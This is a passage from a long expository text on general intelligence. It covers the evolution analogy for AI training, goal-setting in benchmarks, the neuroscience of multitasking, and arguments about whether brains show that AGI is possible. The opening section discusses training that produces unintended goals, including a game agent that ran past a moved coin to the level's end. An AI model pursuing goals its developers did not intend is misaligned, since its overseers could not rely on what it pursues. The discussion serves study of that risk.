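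Pope also denies that modern people are minds trained in one environment and then moved to another. Someone who loves ice cream learned their tastes in a world with ice cream, not on the savanna, so in Pope's terms they are a separate "training run". He thinks it is more informative to compare AI training with how a person's values develop from the brain's reward signals during life.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He finds it far from reassuring if a mind's goals depend on the details of how it learns and what it learns from, because developers keep changing both. He also argues that if people did consciously try to spread their genes, we would surely take that as a hopeful sign for AI, so the fact that they don't must count as evidence in the other direction.

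How much the human example counts as evidence about AI training depends on how likely human goals were to diverge from reproduction anyway. Suppose we start with a 50 per cent estimate that training usually fails to instil the intended goals. If the human divergence was 90 per cent likely given that training usually fails, and 60 per cent likely given that it usually succeeds, the human example should raise our estimate to 60 per cent. Pope would say that selection was bound to produce the divergence however well AI training works, in which case the two likelihoods are equal and our estimate should stay at 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute is about how much selection and training have in common.

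Others question whether human goals diverged so badly from those of natural selection. *The evolution argument sucks* notes that most people want there to be future people like themselves, and that our supposedly misdirected drives led to industry and a population explosion. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* adds that if intelligent species often lost interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of extinct dinosaur or elephant civilisations. But reliable contraception is only a few generations old, and more than half of countries now have too few births to replace their populations. One commenter on the 2026 post more fairly says that people have far more babies than they would by chance, but far fewer than they could.

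The same post accepts the modest conclusion that a process which selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. It objects to using evolution to show that this is likely in AI, now that researchers can study AI directly. Such studies have found small examples. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had behaved perfectly in training, so its success couldn't show whether it was pursuing the coin or the end of the level. This experiment is better evidence than the history of human desires that training can produce an unintended goal, though it can't show how often that will happen in much more capable systems.

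### Should a benchmark require self-chosen goals?

Most intelligence tests set the goal for the test taker. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to work out what the goal is, but the designers chose it in advance. The Levels of AGI scheme treats a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Davidson and colleagues note that some researchers consider setting one's own goals a core part of human intelligence. If those researchers are right, these tests leave out an important part of intelligence.

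Part of this ability clearly belongs in a benchmark. Anyone with a large goal has to set smaller ones, as Dean Grimm did when he decided that Gemini's pilots needed a simulator. A machine that couldn't do this would fail at almost any long project, however well it followed instructions. Choosing a good problem is also a skill, and two biologists with the same equipment and desire to cure a disease may differ greatly in it.

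Requiring a machine to adopt ultimate goals of its own makes less sense. An engineer who builds whatever clients ask for can be just as intelligent as one who builds only what they like. A program that picked its goals at random would pass a test of independence even if it could not learn anything. The requirement could also be dangerous, since it would encourage developers to build machines that pursue goals nobody gave them, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

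A benchmark could instead set a broad aim, such as discovering something useful about a disease, and let the machine choose the question. Experts could then judge both the question and the answer, as they do when they assess a scientist's research.

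## How one brain does many tasks but rarely two at once

A person uses the same brain to cook, drive and do algebra, but hardly anyone could solve an equation while trying a new recipe. Some psychologists think that people's ability to do many tasks and their trouble doing two at once have the same cause. A brain that reuses its parts can learn many tasks quickly, but two tasks that need the same part interfere with each other.

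### Getting a new task right the first time

Psychologists use a method called rapid instructed task learning to study how quickly people take on new tasks. In the neuroscientist Michael Cole's version, people see two words and follow three rules, which specify a property such as sweetness, how to compare the words, and which finger to press. For example, people might be told to press with the left index finger if the words are the same in sweetness. Someone who sees "honey" and "grape" should press, because both are sweet.

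Each rule comes from a set of four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible tasks. People practise a few of them and then face combinations they have never tried. They can respond correctly even on the first trial of a new combination (Badre, 2024, *Cognitive Control*). They need to learn only 12 rules rather than 64 separate tasks. With ten rules in each set, 30 rules would give 1,000 tasks.

Brain scans suggest that people reuse some of the same brain activity when a new task contains a familiar rule. Researchers trained classifiers, programs that learn to identify the rule someone is following, on activity patterns from the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is on the outer side of the front of the brain. Badre reports that these classifiers worked across familiar and new tasks that contained the same rules.

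People are this quick only when they already have the knowledge and skills a task requires. Cole's participants knew what "sweet" meant and how to press a key before they arrived. Learning to read or drive takes much longer because a person also has to develop skills that instructions can't supply.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Reusable parts are not enough for every task. Suppose you press left for red and right for green in game A, and do the opposite in game B. A simple neuron adds up its inputs and signals "left" if the total passes a threshold. If it has one input for each game and one for each colour, no choice of input strengths will produce the right answers in both games.

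The answer is left in two cases, game A with red and game B with green, and right in the other two, game A with green and game B with red. Each pair of cases uses each of the four inputs once, so the two pairs must have the same combined total. But both left cases have to pass the threshold and both right cases have to fall short of it, which is impossible because the left pair would then have a larger total.

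Adding one neuron that responds only to red in game A solves the problem. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex do respond to combinations like this, a property called mixed selectivity. Mixed selectivity gives the brain more distinct patterns of activity, so it can more easily respond differently to the same thing in different situations. Badre describes recordings from monkeys in which the patterns became less varied when the animals made mistakes.

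But a neuron tuned to one combination is little help with others. If the brain had a completely different pattern for red in every game, whatever it learned about red in one would be useless in the next. People seem to use both reusable patterns and patterns specific to one combination. When they switch tasks, they are often slower if only the rule changes than if the rule, the picture and the correct key all change. If they used only reusable patterns, keeping the same picture and key should have helped. The picture seems to remind them of the whole old task, which then interferes with the new one.

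### How monkeys reuse parts of a task

Scans of people's brains can't show what single neurons are doing. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, recorded from neurons in two monkeys as they switched between three tasks. The monkeys saw a coloured shape and looked towards one of four targets to classify it:

| Task | What the monkey judged | Where it had to look |
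|---|---|---|
| Shape | More like a "bunny" or a "tee" | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour, same targets | Green or red | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour, other targets | Green or red | Lower left or upper right |

The middle task uses the same targets as the task above it and the same colour judgement as the task below it. Nobody signalled which task applied, so the monkeys had to work it out from which answers earned them juice. They got between 77 and 92 per cent right, depending on the monkey and the task.

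Tafazoli and colleagues recorded 1,081 neurons in five brain regions in monkeys. They trained a classifier to tell from the activity whether a monkey was looking at something red or green during one colour task, then tested it on the other colour task. It still worked even though the monkeys moved their eyes in different directions in the second task, so it must have detected a pattern for colour rather than for the planned movement. A classifier trained on the direction of eye movements in the shape task also worked in the colour task that used the same targets.

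The colour pattern was shared most clearly in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The sharing was weaker and appeared later in three other regions, and it was not significant in the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. The eye-movement pattern was shared in all five regions.

The monkeys also seemed to use the parts in sequence. In the middle task, the shared colour pattern appeared about 63 milliseconds before the shared movement pattern, and its strength on a given trial helped predict the movement pattern that followed. As the monkeys worked out that colour mattered and shape did not, the colour pattern grew stronger and the shape pattern weakened.

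This is good evidence that a brain can build different tasks from the same parts, but weaker evidence that the parts help with learning, because the monkeys had trained for months and already knew all three tasks. Tafazoli and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether sharing parts helps animals learn new tasks.

Since monkeys also reuse parts, reuse alone can't explain why people can learn so much more. People may have more parts to combine or better ways of combining them. Language must help too. The monkeys sometimes kept improving for about 75 trials as they worked out which familiar task they were doing, whereas a person could have learned this from the words "go by colour".

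### The delay between two quick decisions

People perform much worse when they do two tasks at once than when they do them separately, even when each task is easy. In a typical experiment, they press a key with one hand to show whether a face is male or female, and a key with the other hand to show which of two sounds they heard. If the second stimulus comes soon after the first, they respond to it late, a delay called the psychological refractory period. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* (Szameitat and Ball, 2022) puts this delay at half a second or more in some cases.

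The classic explanation is that people can perceive two things at once and make two movements at once, but can choose only one response at a time. In this account, choosing a response is a central bottleneck for every task.

Suppose a person takes 100 milliseconds to perceive each stimulus, 200 to choose a response and 100 to carry it out. If the sound comes 50 milliseconds after the face, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds but is still choosing a response to the face until 300, so the response to the sound is 150 milliseconds late. If the sound came 200 milliseconds or more after the face, there would be no delay.

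Another theory is that people can make both choices at once, but more slowly, because the choices have to share a limited capacity. The theories make different predictions when both stimuli appear together:

| Theory | Time to respond to the face | Time to respond to the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, face first | 400 ms | 600 ms |
| Equal sharing of capacity | 600 ms | 600 ms |

With a strict bottleneck, the first response should be as fast as it would be alone. With shared capacity, both responses should suffer.

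Abbas-Zadeh, Hossein-Zadeh and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Dual-Task Interference in a Simulated Driving Environment*, compared these theories using a task closer to everyday life. Twenty people drove a simulated car at 80 kilometres per hour and changed lanes to pass between traffic cones. They also saw a picture up to 0.6 seconds before or after the cones appeared, and had to say whether it showed a face or a scene. Having to change lanes at nearly the same time slowed their responses to the picture even when the picture came first, which is hard to explain with a strict bottleneck.

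The researchers then fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. Doing both tasks slowed evidence gathering, as we would expect if the tasks shared capacity, but also added a delay outside that stage. They concluded that people process the two tasks partly at the same time and partly in turn.

### Talking at the wheel

Most drivers can hold a conversation, but driving and talking may still interfere with each other. In *Fast cars, slow words?*, Hansen, Fuhrmeister and colleagues (2026) had German drivers talk about subjects such as a typical Sunday while using a driving simulator. The easy route was an empty road without junctions. On the hard route, they drove on the left, which is the wrong side in Germany, and faced oncoming traffic.

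Among the 20 people analysed, easy driving had little effect on speech, and hard driving had a small effect. On the hard route, people spoke for 78 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent on the easy route and 80 per cent when they weren't driving. They also said less between pauses.

Hansen and colleagues then divided each drive into five-second stretches. If people were switching a bottleneck between the tasks, their speech should have improved when their driving got worse. Instead, the two tended to get worse together. Hansen and colleagues think this happened because the tasks sometimes needed more capacity than people had. But a difficult moment on the road could also have disrupted both at once. Since nobody drove in silence, the experiment doesn't show how much talking harmed their driving.

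Experiments with phones have measured how much a conversation interferes with another task. In 2001 David Strayer and William Johnston had people follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button when a light turned red. During phone conversations, people missed about twice as many red lights and reacted more slowly to the ones they caught. Listening to the radio had no such effect. Hands-free phones were no better than handheld ones, so the problem wasn't just having one hand occupied. In 2006 William Horrey and Christopher Wickens combined the results of 23 studies and found that phone conversations slowed drivers' reactions by about 0.13 seconds on average. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 3.5 metres in that time.

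A few people seem to escape the problem. In 2010 Jason Watson and David Strayer tested 200 people in a driving simulator. The drivers followed a car that braked from time to time while they memorised words and checked sums over a hands-free phone. On average, they took 20 per cent longer to brake than when only driving, and their memory scores fell by 11 per cent. But five of the 200 did as well at both tasks together as at each separately. Watson and Strayer called these people "supertaskers" and calculated that they were too numerous to be a statistical fluke.

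Supertaskers show that not everyone performs worse when doing these two tasks at once. Watson and Strayer tested only this pair, so their results don't show that supertaskers can combine any two tasks.

### Why shared parts cause interference

People can struggle to make two key presses at once, even though billions of neurons in the brain work at the same time. Musslick and Cohen argue in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control* that tasks interfere because they use shared representations, patterns of activity that serve several tasks, and not because the brain lacks processing power.

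Suppose someone who can already read words aloud and name colours sees the word GREEN printed in red ink. She now has to learn to point to a green patch when she sees that word. The quickest way to learn this is to connect her hand movements to the neurons she already uses for reading the word.

This works well until she tries to point to the patch for the word while saying the colour of the ink. The neurons for the word guide her hand, but they are still connected to speech, so she feels an urge to say "green" when she should say "red". The two tasks use different features of the stimulus and different parts of the body. They interfere only because of a third task, reading aloud, which she was not asked to do. If she had developed a separate set of neurons for pointing, the tasks would not interfere, but learning would have taken longer.

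Similarly, Badre notes that people who send a text message during a conversation sometimes say a word they meant to type, presumably because speaking and typing draw on the same knowledge of words.

In a larger example from *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues, 2020), an object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and a person can respond to each by speaking, pressing a key or pointing. This gives 3 × 3 = 9 tasks. A person can do at most three at once, because each needs its own feature and its own kind of response.

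A network can learn all nine tasks with three sets of units, one for each feature, if every set connects to all three responses. But then it can do only one task at a time. If it names the colour while pointing according to the shape, the colour units also affect the pointing and the shape units also affect the speech. Any other pair of tasks has the same problem.

Alternatively, the network could have nine sets of units, one for each task. It could then name the colour, press a key for the shape and point according to the texture all at once, or do any of the other five such combinations of three tasks. But it would need three times as many sets of units, and it would have to learn again, for keys and for pointing, whatever it learned about colours by naming them.

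A network with only three sets of units could also do three tasks at once by dedicating each set to a single task. The tasks would never interfere with each other, but the network could do only three tasks instead of nine. With the same number of units, a network can do a wider range of tasks or do more of them at once, but not both.

### Would a bigger brain help?

Real networks share only some units between tasks, so they fall between these extremes. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) trained 480 small networks on 4 to 30 tasks each. They could predict almost exactly how many tasks each network could do at once by measuring how similar its activity was for different tasks.

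They also showed mathematically that making a network larger helps less than we might expect. The largest set of tasks that don't conflict grows in proportion to the size of the network. But we can't always choose compatible tasks, and when the tasks are unpredictable, the average number a network can do at once grows much more slowly.

A rough calculation shows why even a little sharing matters. Suppose any two tasks have a 20 per cent chance of conflicting, independently of other pairs. Five tasks form 10 pairs, so the chance that none conflict is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, and the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

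The same trade-off appears in more complex networks. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020) trained networks to interpret data from a simulated drone over the sea. Each network received an image and a GPS location, and learned to report what an object was or where it was in the picture. Making the tasks share more units helped the network learn faster, but it made more mistakes when it did two tasks at once. Training the network to do two tasks at once made it use more separate representations and learn more slowly.

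Shared units weren't the only cause of the mistakes. When Ravi and colleagues gave each task its own units, the network still made some errors if it had practised the tasks only one at a time.

### When it pays to share

A brain that shares representations between tasks learns faster but loses some ability to multitask. Sagiv and colleagues worked out when this trade-off is worthwhile. They considered an ideal learner that maximizes its total reward over a fixed number of trials. It can use shared representations, which it learns sooner, or separate ones, which let it do several tasks at once. Each correct response earns 1 point. If the learner does the tasks one after another, it receives a delay penalty of C points on the second task, 2C on the third, and so on.

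Suppose there are 1,000 trials, each with two tasks. To keep the sums simple, assume that the learner gets everything wrong until it masters a method and everything right afterwards. It masters the shared method after 200 trials and the separate one after 400. Its total reward will be:

- Shared: 800 × (2 − C)
- Separate: 600 × 2 = 1,200

The two are equal when C is 0.5. If the second task loses less than half its value when done late, the learner should share representations between the tasks. A learner that values early rewards more than later ones has an even stronger reason to share, because the advantage of separate representations comes late.

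In simulations by Sagiv and colleagues, 70 per cent of trials had one task and the rest had two, three or four. The learner had to estimate its own rate of improvement, and it preferred shared representations over a wide range of conditions. For example, if sharing made learning twice as fast and the learner had a mild preference for early rewards, separate representations were worthwhile only when C was above about 0.75.

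This shows that poor multitasking could be worth accepting in exchange for faster learning, but not that human brains came to share representations for this reason. Sagiv and colleagues assumed that sharing speeds up learning, and they chose the rewards and penalties. Their ideal learner also had to learn each method separately, whereas people may be able to start with shared representations and gradually separate them.

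### What practice changes

People do get better at combining tasks. In 2001 Eric Schumacher and colleagues had people press a key to show where a disc appeared and say a number to identify the pitch of a tone. At first, doing both together slowed them down. After five sessions, they could do both at once almost as fast as either one alone.

This is a problem for the idea that people can never choose two responses at the same time. Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that practice makes each choice so quick that the wait is hard to detect. If practice shortened the choice from 200 milliseconds to 20, for example, the longest possible wait would also fall to 20. They also suggest that people learn to treat a familiar pair of tasks as one combined task.

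Musslick and Cohen object that the second suggestion doesn't explain why practice on one pair of tasks can also help with other, related pairs. They think practice gives each task its own representations. Kelly Garner and Paul Dux found some support for this in 2015, when they scanned people's brains before and after training. The people who improved most at doing two tasks together were those whose brain activity for each task had become more distinct. Separate representations would also explain why learner drivers find it hard to talk while changing gear and experienced drivers don't.

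A central bottleneck explains why so many unrelated tasks interfere, but not why a brain that does so much in parallel would have one. Shared representations provide a reason, but this explanation can become circular, because whenever two tasks interfere, someone could claim that they must share something. To avoid this, researchers need to measure the overlap in brain activity first and then predict which tasks will interfere. Petri and colleagues did this successfully in artificial networks, where they could observe every unit, but it is much harder in people.

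Some of the delay may also come from the effort of managing two tasks. Szameitat and Ball compared groups of people who differ in executive functions, the abilities we use to switch attention and ignore distractions. Dyslexic people, very neurotic people and smokers who had gone without nicotine lost more time or accuracy than their control groups when they did two tasks at once. Frequent video-game players, bilingual people and people who had just drunk coffee lost less. The groups had 10 to 31 people each, so no single comparison is very reliable, but the pattern suggests that people do more than wait for the first task to finish.

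The link between breadth and poor multitasking is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by measuring how quickly supertaskers learn new tasks that resemble old ones. If supertaskers rely more than other people on separate representations, they should learn these tasks more slowly.

### Should a benchmark include multitasking?

People's generality is the range of tasks they can do, so poor multitasking doesn't count against it. If people struggle to do two tasks at once because the tasks share representations, that sharing may also be part of what lets them learn so many.

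A test of breadth should therefore let people and machines do one task at a time, and testers should report any results for simultaneous tasks separately. The test should also require the same system to do every task, because a collection of specialists could otherwise pass even if none of them could learn much. If a job requires two activities at once, testers can treat the combination as a single task. Simultaneous interpreters, for example, listen to one sentence while they translate the previous one.

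Machines can get around this limit in a way that people can't. Ravi and colleagues point out that a network with shared representations can handle several tasks at once if several copies of it run, one for each task. The copies learn nothing extra, but they don't interfere with each other. However, the memory and computation needed increase with the number of tasks. A person who can't do two tasks at once has to find someone else who already has the right skills or can learn them.

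Copying a machine lets it do more work without widening the range of tasks it can do, and it helps less when the tasks depend on each other. If one copy is landing a plane while another talks to the control tower, the first has to send the second its planned maneuvers, and the second has to pass on any change of runway. They would have to exchange this information quickly enough to act on it, and one would have to give way if their plans conflicted.

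## Does the brain show that a general machine is possible?

The human brain, which lets people cook, drive and learn algebra, is a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms. Many AI researchers treat it as an existence proof of AGI, meaning an example that shows something is possible. Birds similarly showed, long before aeroplanes, that something heavier than air could fly. But birds didn't show that a propeller would work, and the existence of brains doesn't by itself show that a computer could have general intelligence.

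### Four premises and three conclusions

The full argument has four premises:

1. The brain is a physical system.
2. People's general ability comes from how that system works.
3. A computer can calculate what any physical system does, as closely as needed.
4. A machine that did the same calculation as a brain would have the same ability.

Few scientists doubt that the brain is physical, and there is plenty of evidence that people's abilities depend on it. Alcohol impairs driving, for example, and damage to one small region can take away the ability to read. The claims about computers are more controversial.

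People use the argument to support three conclusions, which need different assumptions:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Some artefact could have general intelligence | The brain is physical, its ability comes from how it works, and people could in principle build something that works in a similar way |
| A digital computer could have it | A computer can also calculate what a brain does closely enough, and doing so would give it the same ability |
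| Present methods will produce it | Today's training methods can also find a suitable program with the data, time and computing power available |

Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) remarks that, even without a theory of computation, it seems natural that a machine could do something if the brain can. That is reasonable if a "machine" can be any artefact, including one made of artificial neurons. We need a theory of computation to draw the same conclusion about digital computers. The brain can't show that present methods will succeed, because those methods didn't produce it. Evidence that they will has to come mainly from what trained machines can do.

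### Deutsch's argument from universality

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed that a universal Turing machine could carry out every step-by-step procedure, including those nobody had invented yet. Nielsen (2015) recounts in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* that Turing admitted his arguments for this were appeals to intuition. It also isn't obvious that a brain follows a step-by-step procedure.

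*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) turned the proposal into the physical claim that a universal computer could perfectly simulate every finite physical system. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the real system. The computer must work by finite means, so each step can change only a finite part of it, following a rule with a finite description.

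By this principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. So there must be a program that would make the computer respond to any series of inputs as a brain would, including by learning from them. In the essay that the Oxford Martin School published, Deutsch concluded that AGI must be possible, given enough time and memory. The argument provides no method for finding the program, and Deutsch thought in 2012 that nobody was close to finding it.

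The principle itself is harder to establish because, as Deutsch stressed in 1985, logic alone can't prove it. Turing had proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, but logic doesn't rule out a physical device that could. If brains contained such a device, no computer could do everything they do. Deutsch compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists can test only indirectly, by checking whether theories that obey it survive experiments.

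In the full version of his 2012 essay, quoted in the LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, Deutsch says he proved universality in the 1980s. Nielsen is more cautious. He considers a version in which the simulation only has to be as accurate as we like, but must run efficiently on a quantum computer, and says nobody has yet deduced even this from the laws of physics. One obstacle is that physicists don't know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, so they can't be sure a computer could simulate an evaporating black hole. That gap is unlikely to matter for brains, which seem to run on ordinary chemistry and electricity.

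Digital computers also have limited precision. In classical physics a voltage can take any value in a continuous range, but a computer has to store it with a finite number of digits, so, as Deutsch pointed out, a Turing machine can only approximate a classical system. But brains can't depend on perfect precision, because a neuron's voltage varies over a range of roughly 100 millivolts and fluctuates randomly by perhaps a tenth of a millivolt or more. With 17 bits, a computer can record that voltage in steps of less than a thousandth of a millivolt. People can drive despite the much larger random fluctuations in their neurons, so errors that small shouldn't prevent driving.

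The philosopher John Searle has objected that people always compare the mind with their latest technology, as they did with steam engines and telegraph systems before computers. Deutsch replies that the universality of computation follows from known physics and so is not a metaphor. A computer can simulate both a steam engine and a telegraph, while a steam engine can't imitate a telegraph.

### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

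Roger Penrose, the physicist Hassabis mentioned, thinks brains do something no computer can. His argument, set out in books from 1989 and 1994, starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose a program proves statements about arithmetic from fixed axioms and rules, and never contradicts itself. Gödel showed how to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot prove this statement". If the rules proved it, it would be false. So if the rules prove only true statements, they cannot prove this one, which means it is true.

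Penrose argues that something in the brain is not computable. If a program produced a mathematician's ability to recognise truths, he reasons, we could construct the Gödel statement for that program. The program couldn't prove the statement, but the mathematician could see that it is true. He concludes that the ability can't come from that program or, by the same reasoning, from any other.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1960 to an early version of the argument, is that Gödel proved only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent. The program can prove this conditional claim too. The mathematician does better only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people are not always good judges of that. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic from axioms that seemed obviously true, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction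 in them in 1902. If a mathematician's mind runs on a program, that program is probably far too long and messy for anyone to check for consistency.

Even if Penrose is right, known quantum effects would not be enough. Deutsch showed that a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can, though it does some tasks much faster. An ordinary computer could therefore simulate those effects in a brain, perhaps extremely slowly. So Penrose proposes an undiscovered process that links quantum mechanics with gravity. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff think it occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

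This falls into the gap that Nielsen identifies, so known physics can't completely exclude it, but there is little evidence for it. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the necessary quantum states in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, some ten billion times shorter than a nerve impulse. Hameroff and colleagues disputed his figures. If the new process does exist, a machine could presumably use it too, so it would cast doubt only on the conclusion about digital computers.

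### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI is mathematically impossible. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) sets out their argument and replies to it. Landgrebe and Smith say that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system whose behaviour depends on much more than its last step or two, and averaging over space and time loses information about it. In their view, no mathematics can predict such a system well enough, and even an approximation will fail because its errors grow exponentially.

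Rapaport answers that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody currently knows how to build such a model. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop, by showing that the opposite assumption leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no similar proof of impossibility. They accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but say that leading scientists have ruled out the revolution this problem would need. Rapaport regards this as an appeal to authority, and suspects that experts before Newton might have said the same about physics.

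He also questions whether anyone needs a perfect model. Human abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall within that range. Landgrebe and Smith say, for example, that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never met that standard, and neither do Waymo's cars, which crash less often than people do.

Errors that grow exponentially make a system hard to predict, but they don't necessarily stop a simulation from reproducing the system's abilities. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, is a much simpler example than the brain. Suppose the error in a simulation grows tenfold every second. If the starting angle is wrong by a billionth of a degree, the simulation will be wrong by a whole degree after nine seconds. Measuring the angle a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only three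 seconds. But the simulated pendulum will still swing the way double pendulums do, and two real ones released from almost the same position would also drift apart.

In the same way, a simulated brain's thoughts would soon stop matching those of the person it came from. That would be a serious failure in predicting what she will say next week, but it wouldn't matter for building a machine that can learn to drive, since there are many ways to drive well.

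Rapaport adds that people cope with a complex world by using incomplete models of it. They ignore most of what is going on, and couldn't act if they didn't. Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why a machine can't do the same.

### Simulated flights and the Chinese room

The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* argues that a computed model of a brain would leave out the physics of thinking, which it says includes electromagnetic fields as well as nerve impulses. It compares AI researchers to people who build one flight simulator after another and wonder why none has taken them from Melbourne to London. It favours building artificial brain tissue from inorganic materials instead, and so accepts that an artefact could have general intelligence.

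Whether the comparison works depends on what the original system produces. Flight moves people through the air, which no calculation does by itself. But a pilot's brain contributes to the flight by receiving and sending signals, and a computer can do this too. An autopilot is a computer that really does fly the plane. Rapaport likewise says that an emulation of an information processor can be the real thing. If general intelligence is the ability to learn and act well, a computer that sent the right signals to a suitable body would have it.

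Searle's best-known argument is about a different question, whether running a program is enough to produce understanding. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the rules to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are excellent, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough.

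Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, book and room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't. But Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument, even if it succeeds, is not about performance. If the rules also let the room learn new subjects and tasks, it could have general intelligence without understanding anything in Searle's sense. Anyone who thinks intelligence requires understanding would need a further argument that computers can understand. Searle didn't deny that artefacts could think, and as Rapaport notes, he called people's bodies and brains machines.

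### Does general ability need a body and an upbringing?

A brain that had spent its whole life in a jar, with no signals from outside, would not be able to do algebra, which suggests that general ability comes from more than the brain. Tuthill (2026) writes in *The digital sphinx* that animal intelligence emerges from the interaction of the nervous system with the body. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that local circuits near a fly's moving parts often control its behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain.

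The existence proof still holds if we apply it to the body, parents and schools as well as the brain. These are physical too, so a computer could in principle simulate them, or engineers could connect the computer to a robot in the real world. Deutsch expects that a general machine would have to be educated rather than programmed. People born without arms or legs learn to talk and reason, so the machine probably wouldn't need a complete human body.

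A copy of only the wiring of a newborn's brain could do almost nothing. To gain an adult's abilities, it would also need the brain's ways of changing with experience, and years' worth of suitable experience, though it could perhaps go through this faster than a person does.

### Are brains and computers too different?

Some critics object more generally that the existence of one thing doesn't prove that a very different thing is possible. Brains are wet, grow from a single cell and contain neurons that nobody can rearrange without surgery, whereas a computer can change a bit of its memory in a fraction of a second. Given these differences, the critics say, we can't infer that a computer could have an ability just because a brain has it. Some add that the existence of brains doesn't even prove that anyone could make one in another way.

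This is a good reply to someone who argues from the brain alone, but it is less effective against Deutsch, who gives a reason to think the differences don't matter. A chess program can play the same moves on very different chips, because the moves depend on the calculation and not on the material. Critics who reject this for brains have to identify something brains do that a computer can't calculate, such as the undiscovered process that Penrose proposes, or explain why the calculation wouldn't be enough. The claim that nobody could assemble a brain artificially has a similar problem, because brains develop by ordinary chemistry and nobody has found a step that would be impossible in principle to reproduce.

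The critics also suspect that people who worry about AI improving itself contradict themselves, because they treat such an AI as fundamentally unlike a human mind but use human minds to prove that it is possible. There is no contradiction if the AI and the human mind have the same abilities on different hardware. Software that could do a programmer's job could also copy itself or edit its own code, which the programmer can't do with her brain.

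### How much of a brain has anyone copied?

The most direct way to test whether a computer can do what a brain does would be to copy a brain into one. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal processes that cause them. For instance, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style very well, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it would probably make something up. An emulation of her brain would remember the event, or report that it couldn't.

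AGI needs only the right abilities, so a simulation of the brain could be enough. Brain emulation is a way to get those abilities without first understanding how they work. It requires a map of the brain's wiring, called a connectome, and recordings of how its neurons behave. To make the map, researchers cut a dead brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

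| Animal | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | About half | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Fruit fly | Whole brain and nerve cord, about 160,000 neurons | Tens of thousands | Circuits for feeding and grooming, and walking in a virtual body |
| Mouse | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 120,000 neurons | About a million, or 1% of the brain | Activity in pieces of cortex |

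The worm C. elegans shows that a map of neural connections is not enough to emulate a nervous system. Researchers published the worm's map, or connectome, in 1986 after 15 years of work, and there is still no faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has produced a virtual worm that can crawl, but information flows only from its neurons to its body. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm adds simple sensing and moves in a realistic zigzag.

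Much of the difficulty is that a connectome doesn't show how neurons affect one another. Francesco Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons in the worm's head by activating one neuron and watching the others. The signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance.

Researchers published a map of a female fruit fly's whole brain in 2024 and maps that include the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, in 2026. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the 2024 map into a working model. They treated all the neurons as identical units that add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. They set each connection's strength to its number of synapses, counted as positive if excitatory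 and negative if inhibitory, multiplied by a single constant that they found by trial and error. If neuron A has 20 excitatory synapses onto neuron C, and neuron B has 5 inhibitory ones, a signal from A raises C's voltage four times as much as a signal from B lowers it.

Despite these crude assumptions, activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons correctly predicted which other neurons a fly needs to start feeding. This is encouraging evidence that a very rough copy of a brain can keep some of its abilities. But Mineault notes that wiring determines more of what the brain does in flies than in mammals, where learning has a larger role.

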